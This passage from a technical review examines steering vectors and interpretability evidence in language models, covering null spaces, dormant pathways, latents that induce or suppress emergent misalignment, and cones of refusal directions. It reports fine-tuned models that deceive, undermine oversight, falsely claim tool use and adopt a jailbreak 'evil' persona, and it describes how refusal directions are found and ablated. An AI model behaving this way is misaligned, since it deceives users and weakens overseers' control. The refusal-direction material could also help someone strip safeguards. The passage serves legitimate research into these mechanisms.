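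Their argument for a large null space is indirect. A typical model has about 4,000 entries in its state and 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the Jacobian could in principle have rank 4,000. They argue that its effective rank is lower because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways. However, Makelov and colleagues checked GPT-2 small after layer 8 and found that every part of the residual stream affects at least one later component. The null space of a real model may therefore consist mostly of directions with a weak effect rather than none. A large dose can make a weak effect visible, and the linear approximation becomes less reliable as the dose grows.

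Ablation can distinguish vectors that steering cannot. In the three-number example, ablating the state (2, 1, 1) along v = (2, 0, 0) changes it to (0, 1, 1) and lowers the polite logit from 3 to 1. Ablating it along (0, −2, 2) changes nothing, because the state has zero projection on that vector. Steering adds the same vector whatever the state is, but the effect of ablation depends on the state's projection on the vector, which an idle component can change. An idle component also affects monitoring, and the direction that best predicts a trait need not be the one that best produces it. The null-space argument therefore limits what we can conclude from adding vectors, but recording and removing activity provides more evidence.

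A trait can be unified even if many different vectors steer it equally well. Take again the four-number state (3, 1, 0, 0) and the direction v = (½, ½, ½, ½). In the unified network, where every behaviour has half the strength of v·h, adding either (8, 0, 0, 0) or 4v raises v·h by 4, so all four behaviours go from 1 to 3. In the scattered network, each behaviour has the strength of its own coordinate, so adding (8, 0, 0, 0) takes one behaviour from 3 to 11 and leaves the other three unchanged. No other vector can replace 4v in that network if the experimenter scores the behaviours separately. The more unified the trait is, the more vectors can therefore replace the steering vector. An experimenter could test for this by adding several very different vectors that have the same projection on v and checking whether the trait's behaviours still rise together.

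### Tests on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested for equivalent vectors by steering Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a middle layer. For formality, politeness and humour, they built a mean-difference vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and an informal message on the same subject. They then added a random perpendicular vector to v and had the model answer 100 new prompts ten times with each version. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 using a rule based on word lists, sentence length and style.

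Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.2 negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.080 in Qwen and 0.100 in Llama, and no trait exceeded 0.12. They conclude that, in practice, steering works in the non-identifiable regime, where changed output does not identify a unique direction.

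The results don't establish this, partly because the perturbation may have been small. It was reportedly scaled so that the new vector was about as long as v. By the Pythagorean theorem, adding a perpendicular vector to v makes it longer, so the two lengths can be close only if the perturbation is short relative to v. If they agreed to within 1%, the perturbation was at most 14% as long as v, and if they agreed to within 5%, at most 32%. An appendix instead describes a perturbation of length one, which would be a tenth as long as v if v had length 10.

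The perturbation was also random rather than confined to the null space, and Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 20 to 25% of such a vector, measured by squared length, would have no effect on the output. They explain the similar scores by saying that the rest of the vector is diffuse. That is plausible, but the same explanation would hold if the trait had a single, identifiable direction. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length one has a projection of only about 0.02 on any given direction, so it would barely affect a trait that depended on that direction. The test therefore mainly shows that steering tolerates a little noise.

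The steering itself may have done little. Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the random perpendicular vector alone, and it measured 96 to 101% as effective as v. It is more likely that neither vector moved the scores far from their unsteered level than that nearly any random direction makes Qwen as polite as its politeness vector does. If the scores barely moved, the ratio would be close to 100% whatever vector they added. Their results table can't confirm this because it has no column for unsteered answers. They also compared v with the perturbed vector at doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the average formality scores never differed by more than 0.023. The two must agree at a dose of 0, and agreement at the other doses is informative only if formality rises with the dose.

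If the two vectors were equivalent, the scores under v and under the perturbed vector should also have been highly correlated, as predicted before the results were given. With ten random vectors, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation between answers to the same prompt could explain some of the shortfall, and so could a scoring rule that barely responds to the steering.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* provides better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. It compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced the intended effect on average and none was clearly best, although the vectors often pointed in different directions. The effects also varied widely between test cases and were often the opposite of the intended one, so vectors with similar averages may still have acted on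 different cases. For refusal, researchers have searched for concept cones, which are whole sets of directions that all produce the behaviour, as do their positive mixtures.

### Conditions that would restore uniqueness

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four assumptions, any of which could in principle narrow the candidates. One is sparsity, which means the true vector has few non-zero entries. Among the vectors in the table above, this would select (2, 0, 0), the only one with a single non-zero entry. For sparsity to identify the true vector, the Jacobian must roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, and they say it typically does not unless the prompts are chosen carefully. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates, so a trait that is sparse in SAE latents could have thousands of non-zero entries in the residual stream.

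Another approach is to observe the same trait in several environments, such as different prompt distributions or model checkpoints, and keep only what is stable across them. The prompt on which (0, −2, 2) and (2, 0, 0) had different effects is a simple example. They caution that the known theorems recover the underlying variables only up to an invertible transformation, which may still leave many candidates.

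Independent component analysis, a statistical method, can also recover the directions, up to their scale and order, if the traits vary independently of one another and at most one has a bell-curve distribution. Independence is doubtful for the traits they tested, since formal writing tends to be polite, and they call it an idealisation. Their last condition is consistency across layers, which requires a candidate vector to map onto a matching vector at later layers. This should exclude many idle parts, because a vector that is idle at one layer will generally not be idle after the next layer transforms it, though they do not claim that it leaves only one vector.

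They tested none of these conditions and left the comparison to future work. The conditions on environments and layers look most practical for trait vectors, because researchers can add prompts and layers without assuming that traits are independent or sparse.

### Dormant pathways

The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows why it can matter which of several equivalent vectors a researcher has found. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x) and its Jacobian is the row (0, 2, 1). When x = 1, adding (0, 0, 4) changes the output from 1 to 5 through the third value, which the network normally uses. Adding (0, 2, 0) also gives 5, but through the second value, which is zero on every natural input. The two vectors differ by (0, −2, 4), which is in the Jacobian's null space, so measuring the output cannot distinguish them. Recording the hidden values on natural inputs can, because the third value varies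 with x while the second stays at zero.

In this network, a mean-difference vector excludes the dormant middle value. The hidden states for x = 5 and x = 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), so the vector includes the idle first value and the working last one. Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction in GPT-2 small with an optimiser, which can include dormant values.

MLP layers have the large null space that the theory assumes. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer expands to 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space, three-quarters of the total, cannot affect anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues expect almost any MLP layer to contain a misleading direction if it sits between two components that exchange information through the residual stream. They found an effective direction even after replacing an MLP layer's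 weights with random numbers, so the direction's existence depends little on what the layer has learned.

They found the same pattern in factual recall. Copying activity along one direction in an MLP layer could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part, and copying the whole layer did almost nothing. They connect this to the earlier puzzle of why ROME, a method that changes a single fact by editing an MLP layer's weights, also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. They argue that the edit can create a new route to the answer, so its success is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

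Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that (0, 0, 1), a direction in the toy network that both sides regard as genuine, fails the test Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. The test removes the null-space part of a direction and checks how much of the effect survives. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the reduced one, which is 20% of the change.

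This calculation depends on the length of the reduced vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and say in a footnote that this makes the loss worse. In the toy network, rescaling removes the loss. The rescaled vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and copying along it gives 5 again. But the misleading direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) has the same rescaled remainder, so it also passes. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Either way, the test cannot pick out the misleading direction in the toy network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is weak there, although their footnote is mistaken. The test is more useful in GPT-2's MLP layers, where the output weights read 768 dimensions instead of one.

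Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a network's inputs determine how its states vary, and that there is no reason for this variation to avoid the null space, the directions that later layers ignore. In the toy network, every natural state lies along (1, 0, 1), and later layers ignore one of the two nonzero components. Overlap with the null space is therefore ordinary, and they see the result as a fact about the geometry of representations.

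Wu and colleagues were equally unimpressed by the evidence from GPT-2 small. Copying along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of such sentences right without intervention. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that counting flipped answers is too strict a test of a single component, because several components contribute to the choice, and three with this much effect would together reverse the answer. Copying along their residual-stream direction flipped 74.8% of answers. The two groups disagree less about the MLP layer than their papers' titles suggest, since neither believes that the MLP direction shows how GPT-2 normally picks the name.

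Copying the whole MLP layer had an effect of −8%, compared with 46.7% for the one direction. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's addition rule, the rest of the layer must have contributed about −55%. The rule is compatible with calling the direction dormant or with saying that the layer contains two opposing signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but prefer the first because they think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in so many layers.

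Working in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, does not fully solve the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a standard method there to train directions that make the model give a chosen answer. At most of the sites they tested inside the network, these directions had a larger effect than copying the whole state, including at some sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Much of the extra effect came from changes in which earlier tokens the later layers attended to. In one example, where Qwen2.5-0.5B completed a movie review, a trained direction in its final state moved the answer three times as far as switching to the opposite review did.

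They recommend comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the entire state at the same place, because the copy transfers only what the network itself computes. For a trait such as malice, this would mean copying the state from a run whose system prompt calls for malice into a neutral run, and checking whether the steering vector has a larger effect than the copy. The comparison is harder for traits than for single words, because copying every position in a layer requires two inputs of equal length whose tokens line up, and two freely written answers rarely meet that requirement.

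## Experiments that add or remove a direction

Adding a direction and removing it are different tests, and a direction can pass one and fail the other. A direction may produce a trait that the model can also produce without it, just as *MyoD* can make muscle but isn't needed for it. Removing a direction may also eliminate a trait that adding it cannot produce, because the direction supplies only one of several things the trait needs.

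Emergent misalignment is convenient for both tests because fine-tuning on bad advice produces a misaligned model that is closely related to the aligned original. Researchers can add a direction to the aligned model and remove it from the misaligned one.

### The search for latents in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues found the toxic-persona latent through a search that narrowed 2.1 million candidates to ten. They put 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and computed how much each latent's average activity rose. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest averages. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activity at that layer.

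In a second round, the researchers tested the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent they used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, and they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. A judge model rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The researchers replaced garbled, off-topic or absurd answers and refusals with new ones, so the misalignment score is the share of valid answers that were misaligned. Without the cap on incoherence, a latent that ruined most answers could still have scored highly on the rest.

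Wang and colleagues numbered the latents by how much their activity rose after bad training, starting with the largest rise. The toxic persona is number 10. None of the nine latents that rose more is among the final ten, but number 573 is. A large rise is therefore weak evidence that a latent causes the misbehaviour, and the researchers needed steering to find the ones that do. The search did not cover latents whose activity stayed level, so others may produce misalignment equally well.

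Adding each of the ten directions to the original GPT-4o made it significantly misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The subtraction result is the more independent check, because the researchers had picked the ten for their effect when added.

Subtracting a direction is a weaker test of necessity than ablating it. Suppose an answer turns malicious whenever the sum of two contributions is above zero. The state's projection on v contributes 3 and an unrelated mechanism contributes 4. Ablating v leaves 4, so the model is still malicious. Subtracting 10v takes the projection to −7 and the total to −3, so the malice disappears even though v was not necessary for it. Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent as strongly as the 10% cap allowed, which makes this kind of overshoot more likely.

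In another experiment, which did not depend on a judge's opinion of the answers, they added the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the text of the fine-tuning datasets. Its predictions improved on every dataset of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. This suggests that training on wrong advice about cars would strengthen the latent because the latent makes that advice more likely, with the broader malice as a side effect.

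An experiment that adds a latent can show its effect only on the behaviours the experimenter scores. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but it more often claimed to have used tools it lacked, undermined oversight and invented facts about events after its training. A search like the earlier one found a latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes, and adding either one to GPT-4o increased all three behaviours. Adding the toxic persona latent increased the undermining of oversight and the invented facts, but not the false claims about tools.

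### The same search in four open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, four models with public sparse autoencoders. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the misaligned copy with this second copy, instead of with the original model, cancels out changes that come only from learning to discuss the subject.

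The researchers picked 25 to 39 latents per model from those that differed most between the copies. They chose by reading descriptions of what activates each latent, favouring those that mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery or harm. They then added each latent to the aligned copies and judged 240 answers, 30 to each of eight open-ended questions. About a fifth of the chosen latents produced coherent misalignment. As in GPT-4o, how much a latent rose did not predict how well it produced misalignment.

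The strongest was a Gemma 3 latent that is active on attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an "evil" mode. Adding it made 62% of the answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35% in any of the four models. The steered model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. This fits the view that a direction selects a character. The higher rate does not show that the latent explains the effect of fine-tuning well. Vetter and colleagues chose the dose that gave the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers under the 10% cap (9.6% were incoherent), and fine-tuning may never push the latent that far.

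As a control, they also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of 200 that had shifted most. Even at the best dose for each latent, misalignment averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3% for the chosen latents. The averages for the chosen latents are low because most of those latents had little effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's random vectors did about as well as their trait vectors, but probably only because neither moved the scores much. Vetter and colleagues' control shows that misalignment depends on which direction one adds, but it does not rule out that another specific vector would have the same effect as a given latent. They reported no random control for Gemma 3, the model that produced the 62% result.

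Vetter and colleagues then subtracted the successful latents from the misaligned copies. For each latent, the table shows the share of misaligned answers when they added it to an aligned model, and the shares before and after they subtracted it from the three misaligned ones. A language model wrote the short label that names each latent.

| Model | Latent | Added to aligned model | Subtracted: medical | Subtracted: legal | Subtracted: security |
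|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0 → 5.4% | 25.4 → 16.3% | 27.1 → 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 | AI colonization briefing | 4.4% | 35.0 → 4.2% | 25.4 → 8.8% | 27.1 → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5 → 11.7% | 16.7 → 14.6% | 18.8 → 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 | Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9% | 27.5 → 0.4% | 16.7 → 0.4% | 18.8 → 0.8% |
| Llama | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9 → 2.9% | 23.8 → 2.1% | 27.1 → 8.3% |
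| Qwen | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 25.4 → 4.2% | 21.3 → 17.9% | 26.7 → 14.6% |
| Qwen | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 25.4 → 4.2% | 21.3 → 5.0% | 26.7 → 11.7% |

In Llama, the latent that induced misalignment most strongly also suppressed it best. In the other models, a latent's ability to induce misalignment did not match its ability to suppress it. Two Gemma 2 latents induced misalignment about equally well, but subtracting one removed nearly all of it from the misaligned models, while subtracting the other left more than half of it in the legal and security models. Vetter and colleagues say that the top inducers in Qwen and Gemma 2 had a clear effect on the medical models but failed to re-align models across subjects. In Gemma 3, the AI colonization latent induced almost no misalignment, but subtracting it suppressed misalignment better overall than subtracting the jailbreak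 latent did.

These figures are rough because each comes from a single fine-tuned model per subject and 240 answers to only eight questions. One misaligned answer is 0.4% of the total. With so few questions, subtracting a latent about dystopias and the fate of humanity might lower the score by moving the model away from the questions' subjects. Still, the differences between latents in the same model are too large to be sampling noise.

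### Bringing back the Assistant

Bad training also lowers the activity of some latents. In a December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour took the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most in GPT-4o and added each one back to the misaligned models. The latent with the largest drop worked best. It brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1%, while every other latent that re-aligned the models made their answers less coherent.

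Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" latent. It is the autoencoder's most active latent on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them creative, abstract and whimsical. Many of the other strong re-aligning latents are active on advice or on answers in question-and-answer text.

Many of the latents that best re-aligned the model had only a limited ability to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when subtracted from it. Dupré la Tour concludes that the misaligned-persona latents drive misalignment while the re-aligning ones protect against it. Similarly, aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. A simpler explanation may be that weakening the Assistant character does not determine which character replaces it, and the replacement could as easily be whimsical as malicious.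 Dupré la Tour also used one fixed strength for all the latents, so some of the weak ones might have had more effect at a different strength.

Vetter and colleagues had similar results in the open-weight models. Adding a latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced medical misalignment in Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%, and adding one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%. Neither latent is obviously related to malice. An intervention can therefore nearly eliminate a trait without changing whatever produces it, by strengthening something incompatible with the trait.

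### Traits with no room to rise

To show that a direction is sufficient for a trait, a researcher must start with a model that lacks the trait. This is easy for malice, which ordinary chat models almost never show, but many other traits are already at or near their maximum. Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits, using a judge model to score each one from 0 to 100 without steering (the baseline) and at the highest dose, α = 2.5. The gain is the difference between the two scores, averaged over the layers they tried. They sorted the traits into three classes, one of which, the natural traits, has baselines of at least 70 and gains of at most 10 points.

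- A steerable trait has a baseline below 70 and a gain of at least 10, with an upward trend in at least one layer.
- An intractable trait has a baseline below 70 and a gain of at most 10, or the model will not supply the examples needed to build a vector.

The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

| Kind of trait | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
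|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and "evil" |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Autonomous task work | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because the model refused to act it out. The traits that rose most were exaggerated or undesirable styles such as hyperbole, sycophancy and hallucination. Natural traits tended to be ones that developers want. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results rated seven of the 17 therapist traits as desirable and the other ten as undesirable. All six natural therapist traits were among the seven desirable ones.

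A flat dose curve for a natural trait is uninformative about its direction, because a model that already scores 95 for resourcefulness can gain at most 5 points, however good the vector is. Zeng and colleagues infer that agentic behaviour is "encoded as a default, not a dormant direction waiting to be activated", but a default could itself be a direction with a high value. They could have tested this by subtracting the vector, or by instructing the model to be unresourceful and then adding it. They only added vectors to models under ordinary conditions, so their results don't show whether any of the 53 directions is necessary. They also note that they did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length.

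The classes mostly reflect how far a trait can rise above its baseline. Zeng and colleagues tried predicting each label from the baseline alone, without steering, except that they labelled a trait intractable if the model refused to produce examples of it. The predictions matched the full experiment for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. They propose this as a way to save computing time, but it also means that steering added little to the classification.

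A trait labeled intractable may still have a direction in the model. The gain is averaged over layers, so a vector that adds 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the other four has a gain of 8, which would make the trait intractable. The vector for "evil" that Zeng and colleagues transferred into gpt-oss-20b brought the average score to 61.6 at the best layer and dose, with a spread of ±44.4. If that spread is the standard deviation across answers, most answers must have been either very evil or not evil at all, because the largest possible standard deviation for this average on a 0–100 scale is about 48.6. A gate would produce that pattern, but so would a direction that works smoothly until the model refuses.

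Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested which kinds of behaviour steering can produce. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with telling the model to play the part. On a 0–100 scale, steering scored about as high as instructions for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower for character types such as pirates and vegan advocates (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

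Bas and Novak argue that steering fails here because it can strengthen a general disposition but cannot supply the specific knowledge that an impersonation needs. Llama evidently has that knowledge, since it can use it when instructed to. Steering may fail because a mean-difference vector averages over many answers, which preserves what they share, such as a tone, but loses most of the facts that appear in only a few of them. If so, such a vector is better at setting a tone than at producing a complete character, which is some evidence against the idea that steering generally works by selecting a persona.

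The comparison has serious weaknesses. Coherence averaged only 49.3 out of 100 under steering, against about 88 under instructions, and Bas and Novak describe no limit on incoherence like the 10% cap in the misalignment experiments, so many of the low scores may come from broken text. They also compare steered answers with instructed ones rather than unsteered ones, so the 90.8 for personality traits may partly reflect traits, such as agreeableness, that a chat model shows anyway. The averages conflict with their dose curves, where they report higher peaks for character types and formatting habits than for personality traits and misaligned behaviours.

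Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well the vector steered (r = −0.045). A steering test is therefore still needed even when the two sets of examples separate cleanly.

### Why failed removal is ambiguous

A trait can survive the removal of a direction that the model normally uses, because later layers may compensate for the loss. Suppose a direction supplies all 4 units of a trait's strength, and a later layer contains a backup that contributes 3 units only when the direction's signal is missing. Ablating the direction then lowers the total from 4 to 3. This makes the direction look responsible for a quarter of the trait, although it is responsible for all of it in an ordinary run.

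Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. They have seen it mainly when they disable attention heads or whole layers, and later components then compensate for part of the lost effect. This happens within a single run of the model. A later component may do more when the residual stream contains less of the trait, so self-repair doesn't require a special backup mechanism.

Ablating a direction at every layer, as Joad and colleagues did, does not stop a backup that writes along a different direction. A more informative experiment would record what the later layers write in an ordinary run, then force them to write the same thing while the direction is ablated. In the example, this would hold the backup at zero, so the trait would fall from 4 to 0. The drop with the later layers held fixed measures what the direction normally contributes, and the smaller drop when they can respond measures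 how much the model depends on it. Both are meaningful, so anyone who claims that a direction is or is not necessary should specify which they mean.

Compensation can also happen over the course of an answer. Gpt-oss-20b reasons in text before it replies. When Zeng and colleagues steered it with the transferred vector for evil, some refusals still appeared in the reasoning. The model would identify in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and return to its safety policy, even though the vector was still acting on every token. Here the model compensated for an added direction rather than a missing one, but the result shows that the effect at the steered layer can differ widely from the effect on the final answer.

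Vetter and colleagues suggest that removal works best when the latent acts through the same mechanism that makes the particular model misaligned. This would explain their failures without self-repair. A latent could then be sufficient to cause misalignment even if a given model is misaligned through a different mechanism. The explanation is plausible, and it would account for why intervening on the same latent removes misalignment from one fine-tuned copy but not another.

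The paper's measurements only partly fit its explanation. The Machiavellian latent in Qwen ranked 107th by rise in the legal model and 645th in the medical one, so by that explanation it should matter more to the legal model. Yet subtracting it reduced medical misalignment from 25.4% to 4.2% and legal misalignment only from 21.3% to 17.9%. The sarcastic-praise latent fits better, since it ranked fifth in the legal model and subtracting it cut misalignment there to 5.0%. All the fine-tuned copies would have the original Qwen's backup mechanisms, so self-repair does not obviously explain the difference between subjects either, unless legal training strengthened those mechanisms. Measuring the later layers during subtraction would help decide between these explanations.

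### Why successful removal may only close a gate

If removing a direction suppresses the trait, the model depended on that direction under the test conditions, but the trait may still be stored elsewhere, as in the gated network described earlier.

Results from Gemma 2 are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Subtracting the megalomania latent removed about 98% of the misalignment in the medical model. Subtracting a latent for rhetoric that urges collective action removed about 82%, and adding the latent for polite uncertainty removed about 95%. Because these reductions add up to more than 100%, the interventions must overlap in what they affect. They may all lower a single variable, with the misaligned behaviours falling in proportion, or they may all move the model out of a misaligned persona. A single overall misalignment score cannot distinguish these two explanations.

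Such overlap could also mean that almost any strong push would disrupt misalignment. Vetter and colleagues did not test this directly, because they ran their random control when inducing misalignment, not when suppressing it. However, some of their subtractions had little effect. Subtracting a Gemma 3 latent for infidelity advice reduced medical misalignment only from 35.0% to 29.2%, and legal misalignment rose from 25.4% to 30.8%. A strong push is therefore not enough by itself to disrupt misalignment.

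A retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a broad trait can disappear while part of its source remains. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly fine-tuned it on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5% within 35 training steps, but at the end of the retraining it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. On the 44 open-ended questions alone, the two models would have seemed almost equally repaired. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading and does less to undo what the model first learned.

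The same check would be useful after ablating a direction. If a model that became malicious after training on insecure code stops giving malicious answers but still writes insecure code, the direction controlled how the behaviour spread but did not contain all of it. Recordings of internal activity can provide further evidence. After ablation, they would still show the four stored strengths in the gated network, whereas the unified network has no separate strengths for the behaviours.

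## Searches for other directions with the same effect

In principle, infinitely many vectors can match the effect of a steering vector, because parts of a vector may have no effect on the output. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real model has other directions that work, and whether they work in different ways. Researchers optimise one vector after another for the same behaviour, constraining each new vector to be dissimilar to the earlier ones.

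### How the search works

The researcher chooses a score for how well a vector produces the behaviour, such as the probability of a particular answer under steering. The vector r starts as random numbers. Gradient descent calculates how the score would change with each entry of r, moves every entry slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this until the score stops improving. The model's own weights stay fixed. To find a direction that differs from a known direction v, the search removes the overlap after each step:

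r ← r − (v·r)v

Removing the overlap with v keeps r orthogonal (perpendicular) to v, so their cosine similarity is zero. Each later search removes the overlap with all the directions already found. A residual stream with 2,048 entries can have up to 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions.

An informal experiment in 2024 started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, answer in Python when added at layer 8. It then searched for vectors, perpendicular to the first and to each other, that produced the same average activity at layer 16. More than 800 of them made the model write code, usually in Python and occasionally in another language. After roughly the 1,030th vector, most no longer did.

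A small model probably doesn't need 800 separate code features, so the vectors might instead all overlap slightly with one true code direction d. The squared cosine similarities between d and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If 800 directions overlap with d equally, each has a cosine similarity of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The vectors from the search were about 20 units long, so each could have a projection of up to about 0.7 on d. Shortening them to 7 units, the length of the original vector, would shrink this projection, which would explain why the shortened vectors stopped working.

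However, the explanation doesn't account for what happened when the vectors were averaged. Averaging preserves their mean projection on d, so it should also preserve the effect. But the average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, and such averages worked only after being rescaled to a greater length. The model's response must therefore depend on something besides the projection on one direction. The vectors also changed layer 16 in nearly the same way, but the search had rewarded this, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles code without steering.

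### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched more systematically in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They optimised directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added, with a stronger effect when more of the direction is added, and penalised changes to the model's ordinary answers. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has this effect.

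Such a region is a concept cone. Take N perpendicular directions of length one, b₁ to b_N, and combine them using weights that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

Mixing the N basis vectors with nonnegative weights produces an N-dimensional cone, which in two dimensions is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂. Negative weights are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others. At each step, the search scored the basis vectors and a random sample of mixtures, adjusted the basis, and made its vectors perpendicular again.

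Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and the decline was steeper in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have room for more distinct directions because their residual streams are larger, with 5,120 entries in the largest Qwen model tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

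A model with only one refusal mechanism can still have a five-dimensional cone of directions that increase refusal. Suppose refusal depends on a single variable s = w·h, where w has length one. We can choose five perpendicular directions that each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w. Adding a unit vector along any of them to h raises s by about 0.45, and adding a unit vector that combines them with positive weights raises s by between 0.45 and 1. Every direction in the cone therefore increases refusal.

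In this single-variable network, the basis vectors that form the edges of the cone also have weaker effects in larger cones. A basis vector raises s by 1 per unit in a one-dimensional cone, 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.58 in three, 0.50 in four and 0.45 in five. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar pattern and note that the basis vectors tend to degrade first. Separate mechanisms of unequal strength could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show whether there is one mechanism or several.

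The target texts also limit the search. Wollschläger and colleagues generated these example refusals by steering the model with the ordinary mean-difference vector. They then optimised new directions to make the model reproduce those words. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

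Researchers often treat perpendicular directions as independent, because removing one leaves the state's projection on the other unchanged. This is guaranteed only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose a state is (2, 0) and the next layer adds the first entry to the second, giving (2, 2). If we set the first entry to zero before that layer, it gives (0, 0) instead, so removing the first direction has changed the second entry of the output from 2 to 0.

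Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean-difference vector and tracked both through the layers. Ablating either one reduced how strongly the later layers expressed the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the state and the other unchanged at every layer in the set. The definition requires exact equality, but the search only penalises the squared differences, measured at the last token of the prompt.

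Even under this constraint, the search found a refusal direction independent of the mean-difference vector, then several more, each independent of all the previous ones and more effective than a random vector. The effect declined with each new direction. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because the added constraints make the optimisation harder or because a model has only a limited number of independent directions. After removing the directions alone and in combination, they concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

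Representational independence does not by itself show that two directions control a trait through separate mechanisms. Suppose the strength of a trait is the first entry of a state with thousands of entries, and later layers pass the state on unchanged. The directions v = (0.71, 0.71, 0, …) and r = (0.71, −0.71, 0, …) are perpendicular, and adding either one raises the first entry. Ablating v leaves the projection on r unchanged at every layer. Because the state has so many entries, ablating v also barely changes its length, so its cosine similarity with r stays almost the same. The two directions would count as independent even though both act through the same entry. The criterion shows that neither direction affects the other, but both may still affect the same third variable.

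### Cones for true and false statements

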